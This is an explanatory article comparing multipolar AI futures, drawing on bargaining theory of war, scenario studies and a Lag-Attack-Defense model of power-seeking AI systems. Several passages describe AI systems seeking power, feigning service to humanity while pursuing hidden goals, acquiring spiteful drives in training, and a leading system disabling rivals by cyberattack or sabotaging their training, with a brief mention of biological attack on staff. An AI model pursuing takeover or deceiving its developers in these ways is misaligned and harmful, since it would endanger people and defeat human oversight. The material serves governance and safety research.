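# Multipolar AI scenarios: deterrence, negotiated coexistence and transitional fragmentation compared

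## What are the three scenarios, and what does stability mean here?

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which two or more actors with advanced artificial intelligence hold great power at the same time and none can overrule the rest. The actors may be states, companies or AI systems that pursue their own goals, and any of them counts as an AI power if it is strong enough to affect the balance of power. In the contrasting case, a single actor becomes dominant and stays dominant. Researchers in AI governance and AI safety treat the two cases separately because, with several powers, the result depends on how they deal with one another as well as on what each wants. Nearly all of the work is theory and scenario-writing, since nobody has yet seen AI powers settle their differences or fight over them.

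### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition covers a world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could qualify. If its followers favour one another and can detect cheats, outsiders gain by joining, and once everyone has joined, the code functions as a government. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

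A singleton appealed to Bostrom because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for space, that many independent agencies may fail to solve. The danger is that a bad singleton lacks the outside checks that neighbours provide. When one state among many ruins itself, others overtake it or invade it, some of its people emigrate, and better-run countries give reformers a model. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend only weakly supports a further step from nation states to a singleton, since the number of sovereign states has grown since 1945. He also granted that some technologies, such as cryptography, may work against central control.

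Chapter 11 of Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence covers multipolar outcomes, and much of it is about economics. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, Bostrom compares human workers to horses after the arrival of the car, arguing that once machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply, wages will fall below what a person needs to live, though people who own capital could grow enormously rich. He also argues that a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. A second technological leap might lift one power above the others, or the powers might unite by treaty, though ensuring compliance would be the hard part.

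Later definitions of the multipolar case do not quite match. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a one-line wiki entry, covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Grace (2015), in *Event*, an announcement for a workshop on the subject, asked for more: a society that goes on containing a large number of "similarly influential agents". Two very unequal powers satisfy the wiki entry and fail Grace's definition. For questions of war and peace, two powers are enough, and they may be unequal, so long as neither can overrule the other. (Scholars of international relations would call a world of two powers bipolar. Writers on AI seldom bother.)

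One power can overrule the others if it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion hosted by Grace (2014), participants argued over whether the United States had such a lead just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One reader thought it could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its stock and gone on to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large piece of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42, so losing a few cities would not have broken it. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, since a would-be ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. This difference makes deterrence possible, because several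 powers can each be capable of wrecking the world without any of them being able to dominate it.

### States, firms and AI systems

Much writing on multipolarity conflates different kinds of power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post in favour of decentralised AI, puts them all on one spectrum, from a single AI system under one global authority to a diverse network of AI agents, humans and hybrids, with a few nationalised projects or a broad array of companies in between. The spectrum is useful for counting actors, but it doesn't show how much their means of exercising power differ.

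Rival states that control their AI systems have armies, territory, a long record of keeping and breaking treaties, and in some cases nuclear weapons. Firms have no lawful armies, and governments can tax them, break them up or nationalise them, so their influence comes from others depending on them. AI systems acting on their own goals are the least familiar case. Some may be copies of one another, some may be able to read one another's code, and they may not need living humans for anything.

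*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes an example of each. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They are meant to aid decisions under uncertainty and are not predictions. In "Big AI", three American firms gain roughly 85% of the market for advanced systems, and in one ending they force the European Union to weaken its data rules by threatening to withdraw their services. In "Arms Race", the United States and China run rival secret state projects. In the darker ending of "Take-off", the AI systems only pretend to serve humanity while pursuing goals their developers never intended.

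In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future. They consider only AI systems that seek power for themselves. Counting these systems can give a different number of powers than counting states. Two governments may face each other as equals while the systems they believe they command have aims of their own. Those systems may also be more alike than the governments. In "Arms Race", for example, China steals the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained system) and uses them to speed up the training of its own models.

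### What keeps the peace

In a simple example, two AI powers, A and B, contest 100 units of a resource such as computing power, energy or territory. Each now controls 50.

Deterrence is peace that holds because each side expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking or seeking dominance. Suppose A and B each have 50 units. If A attacked, it would always win B's 50, but B's retaliation would destroy 70. A would end with 30, fewer than it has now, so it doesn't attack. B reasons the same way, so peace holds without either side promising anything.

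Negotiated coexistence is peace that holds because the powers have agreed on a division of resources or aims and can bind themselves to it. A and B might settle on 50 each or on 60 and 40, or they might build a joint successor system that pursues a compromise between their goals. The binding matters more than the exact split, because a promise that A can drop next year, when it is stronger, leaves B about where it was before. In the bargaining model of war, this is one reason parties fight over things they could have divided.

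Transitional fragmentation is a period in which several AI powers hold shifting leads over one another, with neither reliable deterrence nor a binding agreement. A may hold 50 units this year and 70 the next. Neither side knows how much damage retaliation would do, and any talks produce only statements of intent. This period falls within the transition window, which runs from the arrival of AI systems that can shift the balance of power until the outcome can no longer change.

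These names are not standard. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system controls everything, with "AI polytheism", a roughly stable world of many. The second definition includes stability, which is the point in dispute. Özcan and colleagues use two axes that don't specify what restrains the powers, so standoffs and agreements appear in several of their scenarios, sometimes in the same one. There is also no clear boundary between these scenarios and a singleton. If a treaty creates an agency strong enough to stop any signatory from breaking it, the world has a single agency at the top and meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

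One scenario can also turn into another. "Arms Race" begins as a fragmented contest in which the United States refuses a pause on military AI because nobody could verify it. In one ending, China then blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI work. Both sides back down and pause some military programmes, and outside auditors move into the main data centres and chip factories. Within months, the race has become a standoff and then a partial agreement. In "Unstable Pause", an ending of the "Diplomacy" scenario, an agreement gives way to competition. The two governments agree to keep their companies' most capable models from public release, but in 2031 each starts a "controlled pilot" that its generals treat as a race for scientific advantage.

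### Four tests of stability

A peace is stable if it can survive the things that are likely to go wrong. For AI powers, these questions cover most of them:

1. Does a crisis reward striking first? Suppose a surprise attack would disable most of B's forces, so that B could destroy only 20 units in reply. A would come out with 80. If B has the same option against A, each has reason to move before the other as soon as a clash looks likely, even if both would have preferred quiet.
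2. Does the peace survive a shift in relative power? Suppose B learns that next year A will have defences that make retaliation harmless. Waiting may then cost B everything. An attack today would leave B with 30 units on the original figures, and 30 is better than nothing. An attack made for this reason is a preventive attack.
3. Does it survive a new entrant? A third power, C, has signed no agreement and has no share in a split of 50 and 50. A threat large enough to hold off A may be too small against A and C together.
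4. Does it survive an error or a false alarm? B's sensors report an attack that is not happening. If B can afford to wait and check, nothing follows. If B's systems retaliate within seconds, they destroy 70 units by mistake and A may answer in kind.

The same questions apply to a negotiated peace, with "break the deal" in place of "strike". The tests can conflict. Automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack because it is so fast that the attacker has little hope of preempting it, but that speed also leaves no time to discover that an alarm was false.

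The danger of a first strike is an argument against both multipolar and unipolar worlds. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the constant possibility that some AI actor attempts a takeover as a risk of a multipolar world. It also lists, as a risk of a unipolar project, the chance that rivals who already have civilisation-destroying weapons find the takeover credible and attack first. Both risks involve striking first, either to gain dominance or to prevent it, and the danger is greatest while a bid for dominance is under way.

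"Arms Race" is fiction, so it cannot show that any peace would hold, but it is good practice for applying the tests. Before the crisis, projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI by 2029. Chinese leaders wonder whether missile defences, cyberattacks and drone swarms could then neutralise a nuclear arsenal before launch. This shift in relative power moves them to act. In the ending called "Hot War", they invade Taiwan, and largely automated command systems on both sides fire back within seconds, with hardly any human review.

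In the other ending, "Multipolar World", the audited truce holds up better. Each side repeatedly accuses the other of cheating, and cyberattacks on AI infrastructure lead to threats of missile strikes, but neither side will escalate on intelligence it cannot verify. The reverse is just as plausible, since a government that cannot verify good news might refuse to believe it. The truce also survives a new entrant. The European Union argues that it cannot monitor what it does not understand, and wins the right to its own advanced AI on condition that Washington and Beijing jointly oversee its supply chain. The truce is most vulnerable to a shift in power, because more efficient training methods could let someone build a dangerous system in a small underground cluster that no auditor visits. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, the hope of lasting peace depends on tamper-proof chips that are still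 two years away.

### Stability and human interests

A peace could pass all these tests and still be bad for people. If A and B are AI systems, a 50-50 split of the 100 units may be stable yet leave nothing for humans. Bostrom wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and that one might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every challenge. Lasting that long would make a bad order worse. Even in "Multipolar World", where humans stay in charge and avoid war, governments restrict commercial AI so heavily that markets crash, and many workers stop investing in their careers.

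Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, tentatively, that several AI powers would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is only a ten percent chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share them, and humans might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that constant fighting among the systems could make several powers more dangerous than one, since humans might die as bystanders.

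Another weakness of their example is that it treats the draws as independent. If developers all train their systems similarly, the systems may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and a thousand of them would then offer little more safety than one. A friendly tenth of the systems also protects humans only if the other nine tenths have some reason to bargain with it. If the majority can reach a lasting settlement among themselves, the friendly minority will have no later crisis in which to renegotiate the terms.

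## Why would rational AI powers fight instead of settling?

Political scientists have long asked the same question about states, and much of the writing on conflict between AI systems draws on their answer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that wars are destructive and yet keep happening. If both sides could foresee how a war would end, they would do better to adopt that result at once and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show both why fighting looked attractive and what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred.

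Fearon thought that wars happen partly because leaders can be irrational, and partly because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. But he set these explanations aside to ask whether war could happen without them. The same question is useful for AI powers, because people often hope that very capable systems will be too sensible to fight.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B could go to war over the same 100 units. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. If A has a 0.6 probability of winning, it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war.

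This interval is the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B (as shares of the prize), the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the total cost of the war, here 20 units. Unequal power shifts the range but does not close it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, A would insist on at least 80, and B would still rather concede 80 than fight for an expected payoff of zero.

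The result assumes that there is a true probability that A wins, even if the sides estimate it differently, that neither side prefers a coin flip for everything to a certain half, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since rivals can add payments, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts.

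Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that fighting over an indivisible prize is a commitment problem, meaning that a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. Suppose the 100 units are a single object that nobody can split. A lottery that awards it to A with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, ten more for each than war. War is also a lottery, but a destructive one, so even sides that like to gamble should prefer the peaceful lottery. However, the loser may refuse to hand over the prize after the draw. The textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* still lists indivisibility as a separate reason why AI agents might fight.

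### When power is about to shift

The clearest commitment problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide 100 units in each of two periods, and a war in the first period decides the division in both. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, and, as before, each side loses 10 units if they fight.

If B attacks now, it expects a payoff of 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the full 100 units now. In the second period, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B, so A will offer 10 and B will accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to B, which is less than the 130 it expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

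The war is wasteful because it leaves 180 units in total, while peace would leave 200. A expects only 50 from the war, so it would gladly promise B 140 over the two periods and keep 60. But B has no reason to believe that promise, because A would have to hand over at least 40 units when B could no longer insist on more than 10.

Neither side has made a mistake here, since they agree on the odds and understand each other's motives. B doesn't expect A to attack later, either. As Fearon put it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. His example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon didn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

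Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the most A can credibly promise B is all 100 now, plus whatever remains later after A has received its own war value. That war value will be 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, which leaves 30 for B, so the total is 130, exactly what B expects from attacking. The example is therefore on the boundary of Powell's condition, and B attacks because A makes the offers in the second period and will not offer 30 when B would accept 10. If A's later chance of winning were 0.9, the best credible promise would fall to 120 and B would attack no matter who made the offers.

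The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because A can compensate B gradually during a slow rise but has too little time to do so during a sudden one. A could also avoid war by limiting its rise. If it held its later chance of winning to 0.5, B could count on 40 units in the second period and 140 overall, and would not attack. A would then keep 60 units, ten more than it expects from war, but B would have to be sure that the limit was real.

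States may be slower to act on this logic than it implies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers who have never seen a decisive AI lead may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either side fighting a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it also warns that states might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Policymakers' disbelief therefore offers little protection, because it would fade just as the shift in power became largest.

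Uncertainty about motives can also lead rational powers to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state A that is close to a decisive strategic advantage. Only A knows whether it would use that advantage to violate state B's sovereignty. A sends B a message, and B then decides whether to attack first. If A would show restraint, it wants B to know. But if sending the message requires no sacrifice, A would send it even with the worst intentions.

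A large advantage for whoever strikes first can also make a deal impossible. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the one-period example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 units to refrain from attacking, while B needs at least 45 and so will concede no more than 55. No split satisfies both, even though each would still prefer an enforceable 60–40 division to an even fight. Fearon thought such extreme cases were rare among states. He expected first-strike advantages mostly to narrow the range of acceptable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

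### What each side hides

War can also begin without a shift in power, because one side does not know how much the other will concede. In the single-period example, where A wins with probability 0.6, suppose war would do 30 units of damage to B with probability 3/4 and only 10 with probability 1/4. B knows which, but A doesn't. B would concede up to 90 units if it expects 30 units of damage, but only up to 70 if it expects 10.

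If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If it demands 90, it expects 3/4 × 90 + 1/4 × 50 = 80. If A is rational, it therefore demands 90 and accepts a one-in-four chance of a war that both sides will regret.

B could announce that it is tough, but the weaker B would say so as well. Fearon showed that in a game of this kind mere announcements do not change A's demand or the risk of war, provided A does not choose its demands at random. For A to believe a signal, B must sacrifice something to send it, as when it mobilises troops, and such signals can themselves bring war closer.

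The sides may also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But it could not convince Russia of its strength without revealing the plans its chances depended on.

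AI systems may be able to prove facts about themselves that no military command could, perhaps by letting a rival inspect a copy, but it is less clear whether such proof would bring peace. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak. The attacker chooses a minor attack, which has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a major attack and 1 for no attack. If the defender's AI can prove that the defender is strong, a strong defender will use that proof and the attacker will stay away. But the attacker will then infer that a silent defender is weak and launch a major attack. A weak defender would be safer if its AI could commit to silence in advance.

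### Miscoordination and the taste for conflict

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) extends Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton calls a conflict costly if all parties would have preferred some other available outcome. Rational agents can end up in a costly conflict because they miscoordinate, cannot commit to a settlement, or have private information that they cannot or will not disclose.

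Fearon leaves out miscoordination because he assumes that the sides find a good equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton assumes only that each agent does its best given what it believes about the others. Under that assumption, two drivers heading towards each other can crash if each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, because each then has good reason to drive straight on. AI powers that have committed to incompatible demands would be in the same position.

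Clifton treats separately the case where conflict is not costly to one party, so no peaceful outcome suits everyone. An agent might be purely spiteful and act as if its only aim were to make another agent worse off. Or it might be unforgiving and prefer punishing its rival forever to accepting anything less than its favoured settlement. Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely, but milder versions, which he calls conflict-prone preferences, can still do harm by shrinking the bargaining range. An appetite for risk is another such preference.

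To add spite to the one-period example, suppose B values each unit A loses as much as a unit it gains itself. B used to accept any split that gave A up to 70. It now accepts none that gives A more than 60, because A's losses in a war offset B's own. If A feels the same way about B, A will accept nothing below 60, so 60 to 40 is the only split both will accept. Both sides now care only about the gap between them, and a war that takes the same amount from each leaves that gap unchanged, so the destruction no longer gives either side a reason to settle.

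### How training could produce spite

Ordinary training methods might produce a spiteful AI, even though nobody would set out to build one. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic desire, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. One way the paper says this desire could arise is through training that rewards an AI for how well it performs relative to others.

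Two AI systems might be trained on a game in which each can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and its opponent's by 10. If the trainer rewards each system for its own points, the system learns to avoid the action. If the trainer rewards whichever system finishes ahead, the action is worth taking because it improves the system's relative position by 9 points. Training then strengthens whatever leads the system to take the action, which could be a calculated wish to win or a simpler drive to hurt opponents. Both work equally well in every game of this kind, but a system that has acquired the simpler drive may keep it in settings where systems are not ranked against each other.

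Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, analyses this incentive in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. In a ranked tournament with only two entrants, one side's loss is the other's gain. With many entrants, hurting a randomly chosen opponent helps little, since that opponent is probably not a close rival. The incentive returns at full strength if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, a situation uncomfortably like a race between two leading AI powers. Oesterheld proposes splitting the field in half, having each half play only against the other, and ranking entrants only within their own half. Nobody would then gain from sabotage, but the results would be less informative, since each entrant in a field of 40 would face about 20 opponents instead of 39.

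Spite could arise in other ways. Macé and colleagues note that a reputation for vengefulness makes others give way, so training might favour real vengefulness. A system that imitates people may copy their grudges. If the threat of a harsh punishment deters everyone during training, the punishment is never carried out, so training never penalises its harshness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that tasks in which agents compete for control of a limited resource could select for similar traits.

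Evidence from existing systems is suggestive at best. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports that some language models try to maximise their own payoff while others favour an advantage over their peers. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models in a debate became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when the prompt told them they were competing, and hardly seemed competitive otherwise. Behaviour that depends so heavily on the prompt is weak evidence of a lasting preference. Macé and colleagues are unsure whether developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong, because nobody can yet predict how drives formed early in training shape a system's eventual goals.

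### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues informally that the list of causes is exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases. If the agents have full information, can make conditional commitments and can draw lots together, a known result in game theory guarantees an efficient equilibrium that leaves each of them better off than it could ensure alone. So if every equilibrium involves conflict, the agents must lack at least one of these. If a peaceful equilibrium exists and they still fight, they have either settled on a bad equilibrium or misjudged one another's strategies. One edge case is an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects that others punish cooperators.

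Powell's work tests the list well by describing a cause of war that looks different from the rest. Suppose that keeping the peace requires each side to spend 12 units on weapons, and that a war would end this need. After a 60–40 split, A has 48 units left and B has 28. War would give them 50 and 30, so both prefer it to an armed peace, even with no secrets and no shift in power. The list still covers this case under "inability to commit", since both would do better still if they could commit to disarm. But Powell warned that this idea becomes a catch-all label if it works differently in every case. With an entry that broad, the list may be exhaustive but gives limited guidance about where to look for danger.

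Another of Powell's cases is a bigger problem for the list. Factions inside a state may fight over how to divide its wealth, and this can drive the state into a foreign war that it would have avoided as a single actor. An AI power made up of a government, several firms and their AI systems is hardly a single actor. The list could still work if each faction counted as an agent, but an analysis of two powers would then have to cover perhaps ten agents.

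Knowing what can cause war is not enough to predict when one will happen. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the hidden-cost example, A demands 90 whether or not war follows, and the outcome depends on which B it happens to face.

The list also assumes that AI systems maximise expected utility, meaning that they weigh each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives some support for this assumption. It found that language models have strong, consistent and stable preferences about how to spend their time, many of which their developers do not seem to have trained on purpose. However, consistent choices between tasks do not establish that a system would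 choose consistently between gambles, such as whether to go to war. The finding also raises a concern, because if preferences can appear without anyone intending them, a preference for conflict might too.

If the assumption fails, the list is incomplete. Two systems with the same data could disagree about who would win because the problem is too complex for them. Fearon called this bounded rationality and left it out of his theory, but he suspected that it might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness in a crisis had led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances of winning.

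### The view that rational agents never fight

Some people who think about bargaining between AI systems reject most of this. They argue that war wastes resources, so two agents fight only if they disagree about how the war would end, in which case at least one of them must be wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would share what they know, reach the same forecast and divide the resources accordingly. If they could not agree on a forecast, they could fight a simulated war, or a real one over one percent of the territory, and bind themselves to accept the result. They think a theory is wrong about rationality if it implies that rational agents will predictably end up worse off than they need to be.

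The argument works well for wars caused by mutual overconfidence, but it does not address commitment problems. In the two-period example, A and B agree about everything, including the forecast, and B still attacks. Simulating the war would not help them, because once A had grown stronger, it would have a strong incentive to ignore the result.

Defenders of the view answer that a sufficiently rational agent can bind itself. That makes the claim close to true by definition and leaves open whether any actual AI system will qualify. The other side must also be able to check that the agent is bound, and even a very intelligent system may be unable to convince a suspicious rival that what it shows is real. The claim about sharing information has a similar problem. If A has a secret weapon, telling B about it may ruin the advantage. B could promise a larger share in return for proof, but A would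 have to trust that promise before revealing anything. None of this prevents fights driven by spite, because a spiteful agent may get exactly what it wants by fighting.

The optimists have a stronger case about very advanced systems, which might inspect one another thoroughly or jointly build a successor to carry out a treaty. Clifton takes these possibilities seriously but doubts they will arrive in time. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. A system that stopped to make itself more transparent might also fall behind a rival that did not. Partial progress could even make matters worse, because an agent that gets somewhat better at making believable commitments may use that ability to make more threats.

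## How long can a fragmented transition last, and how does it end?

During transitional fragmentation, AI powers can bargain with one another, but nobody can count on this continuing, because one power may get far enough ahead to disable the others. How long the period lasts depends mainly on how large the leads are and how fast a leader can turn its lead into lasting control.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

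Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AI powers would probably be safer for people than one, and they built a model to work out which outcome is more likely. In the model, two AI systems each seek power for themselves. Each system's takeoff begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. A finished defence stops every attack, and an attack permanently disables any rival without one.

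Whether the first system to take off (the leader) disables the second (the follower) depends on three durations. The lag is how much later the follower begins its takeoff. Attack time and defence time are how long a system needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The leader disables the follower if the leader's attack time is shorter than the lag plus the follower's defence time.

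Suppose an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 15. If the follower is 10 days behind the leader, its defence is ready 25 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, which is five days too late, so there is a single winner. If the lag is 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. Because the follower starts later, it can lose even when defending is quicker than attacking.

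In this model, the length of the takeoff makes no difference. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the leader in the first case attacks on day 120, five days before the follower is ready on day 125. If it lasts 500 days, the leader attacks on day 520 and the follower is ready on day 525, so the gap is still five days. A wider gap in ability also makes no difference unless it changes one of the three durations. Bostrom had argued that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between projects.

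This result assumes that both takeoffs last equally long. Making a system safe might slow its takeoff. A follower only three days behind, whose takeoff lasts three days longer than the leader's, would have its defence ready on day 21, one day after the attack.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with probabilities. A single winner is certain if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to be months, the attack to take days and the defence to take about half as long as the attack might think there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of these conditions holds. The chance of a single winner would then be at least 92 percent, because the leader can also win when the attack takes longer than both, as in the 10-day example. But if the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with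 modest uncertainty about each, the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3 percent.

The balance between attack and defence therefore matters a great deal, and the best evidence on it comes from computer security. Suppose a network has 100 flaws and each side can find one at random. The defender has only a 1 in 100 chance of repairing the flaw that the attacker found. If both sides can find all 100, the defender repairs everything and the attack fails. Large enough investments thus favour defence, but finding most of the flaws is not enough. If each side independently finds 90, the attacker almost certainly still has one that the defender missed.

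Defenders have recently had some help from AI models that find software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. Anthropic had let partners use the model to find and fix bugs before the public release. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has since restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

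Such head starts shorten defence time, one of the changes Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. But a count of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many remain, and the network example suggests that the remaining flaws matter most. The arrangement also depends on the developer of the strongest model wanting its rivals to be secure.

### When an attack is worth the risk

In the simple model, a leader attacks whenever it can, but a fuller version has the leader weigh the possible results first. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the follower alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 40. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which is more than 60 when *p* exceeds one third. If failure brings heavy retaliation and is worth −100, attacking has the higher expected value only when *p* exceeds 0.8.

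In general, the leader attacks if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*), where *V* is the value it places on victory, *N* on not attacking and *F* on a failed attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect *V* to be far higher than *N* or *F* for most AI systems that seek power, so they expect the leader to attack unless failure would be substantially worse than not attacking. If failure would be no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

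Waiting may also lose its value over time. A leader that fears the follower will overtake it might value "no attack" at 45 instead of 60. With failure still at 40, the threshold falls from one third to one twelfth. This is the logic of preventive attack, with the stronger side as the attacker. Developers could raise the threshold by building systems whose satisfaction levels off as they gain more. If victory is worth only 70, with "no attack" at 60 and failure at 40, attacking is the better choice only when the chance of success is above two thirds.

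So far the leader has known that it leads. Suppose instead that a system knows the gap is 10 days but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. With the durations used above, its attack succeeds against a defending rival only if the system is ahead, so its chance of success is 0.5. That is high enough to justify attacking if failure is worth 40, but far too low if failure is worth −100. For a system that is behind, −100 is more realistic, because it has no defence while it prepares its attack, and the leader's attack arrives first.

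Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about who leads makes systems defend. But this holds only if a follower can finish its defence in time. With a 3-day lag it can, so defending protects a system whether it is ahead or behind. With a 10-day lag, a follower that starts to defend at once still finishes five days too late, so uncertainty gives a system much less reason to defend.

More rivals make attacking less attractive, since the attacker has to beat all of them to rule alone. If it has a 0.7 chance of beating each rival and the chances are independent, it has a 0.49 chance of beating two, 0.34 of beating three and 0.24 of beating four. With the original values, attacking three rivals would be barely worthwhile, and attacking four would not be. Dividing its resources among several attacks would lower its chances further.

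The advice to keep AI systems unsure of one another's strength conflicts with Fearon's account of war, in which hidden strength is a cause of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that information prevents wars when rivals can make and keep a deal, but the main version of their model has no deals. They leave bargaining out because a leading power that had taken concessions would still gain by attacking. This is again a commitment problem, so the model is a poor guide to any world in which AI powers can bind themselves to agreements.

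The model also treats a conflict as a single event that one side is certain to win. The paper mentions an alternative in which each side's probability of winning depends on its resources. If the leader commits *C*1 units of computing power and the follower *C*2, the leader's chance might be *C*1<sup>*m*</sup>/(*C*1<sup>*m*</sup> + *C*2<sup>*m*</sup>), where *m* measures how strongly extra resources affect the odds. With 60 units against 40, the leader's chance is 0.6 if *m* is 1 and about 0.88 if *m* is 5. When *m* is 5, the leader would attack even if failure were worth −100. The shape of the takeoff therefore matters after all if the size of the gap affects who wins.

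### Can a leader pull away?

A leader that cannot disable its rivals today may still outgrow them. The usual fear is that it will do so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The leader's advantage then depends on how long its lead is compared with the time its capability takes to double. With a lead of 12 weeks and a doubling time of 3 weeks, the leader's capability doubles four times before its rival starts, making it 16 times as capable. If doubling takes 24 weeks, the same lead makes it only about 1.4 times as capable.

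How long a fragmented transition lasts also depends on the returns to intelligence. If each gain makes the next one proportionally easier, capability grows exponentially, and the ratio between two rivals stays the same as long as the time lag between them does. If returns diminish, followers catch up in relative terms. Suppose each rival adds 10 units of capability a month and one is three months ahead. The leader is twice as capable when the totals are 60 and 30, but only 5 percent more capable when they are 630 and 600.

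People who expect several AI powers to survive argue that growth will be slow enough for something like the second case. Training a new model can take three to six months, so even a very clever system would complete few rounds of improvement during a close race. Known scaling laws show sharply diminishing returns, since each equal improvement needs a multiple of the previous resources. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. These arguments are based on how AI companies work today, and a system that could learn new skills continuously, without training a successor, might improve much faster.

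The leader must also convert intelligence into power before its rivals catch up, and some methods are too slow for a race measured in months. Elections are held only every few years, and buying up all the computing power or hiring away rivals' staff would probably take longer than the lead lasts. A cyberattack could work faster, by erasing a rival's model or quietly introducing errors that spoil its training. A biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks or months to prepare. Whether the leader could complete any of these again depends on the balance of attack and defence.

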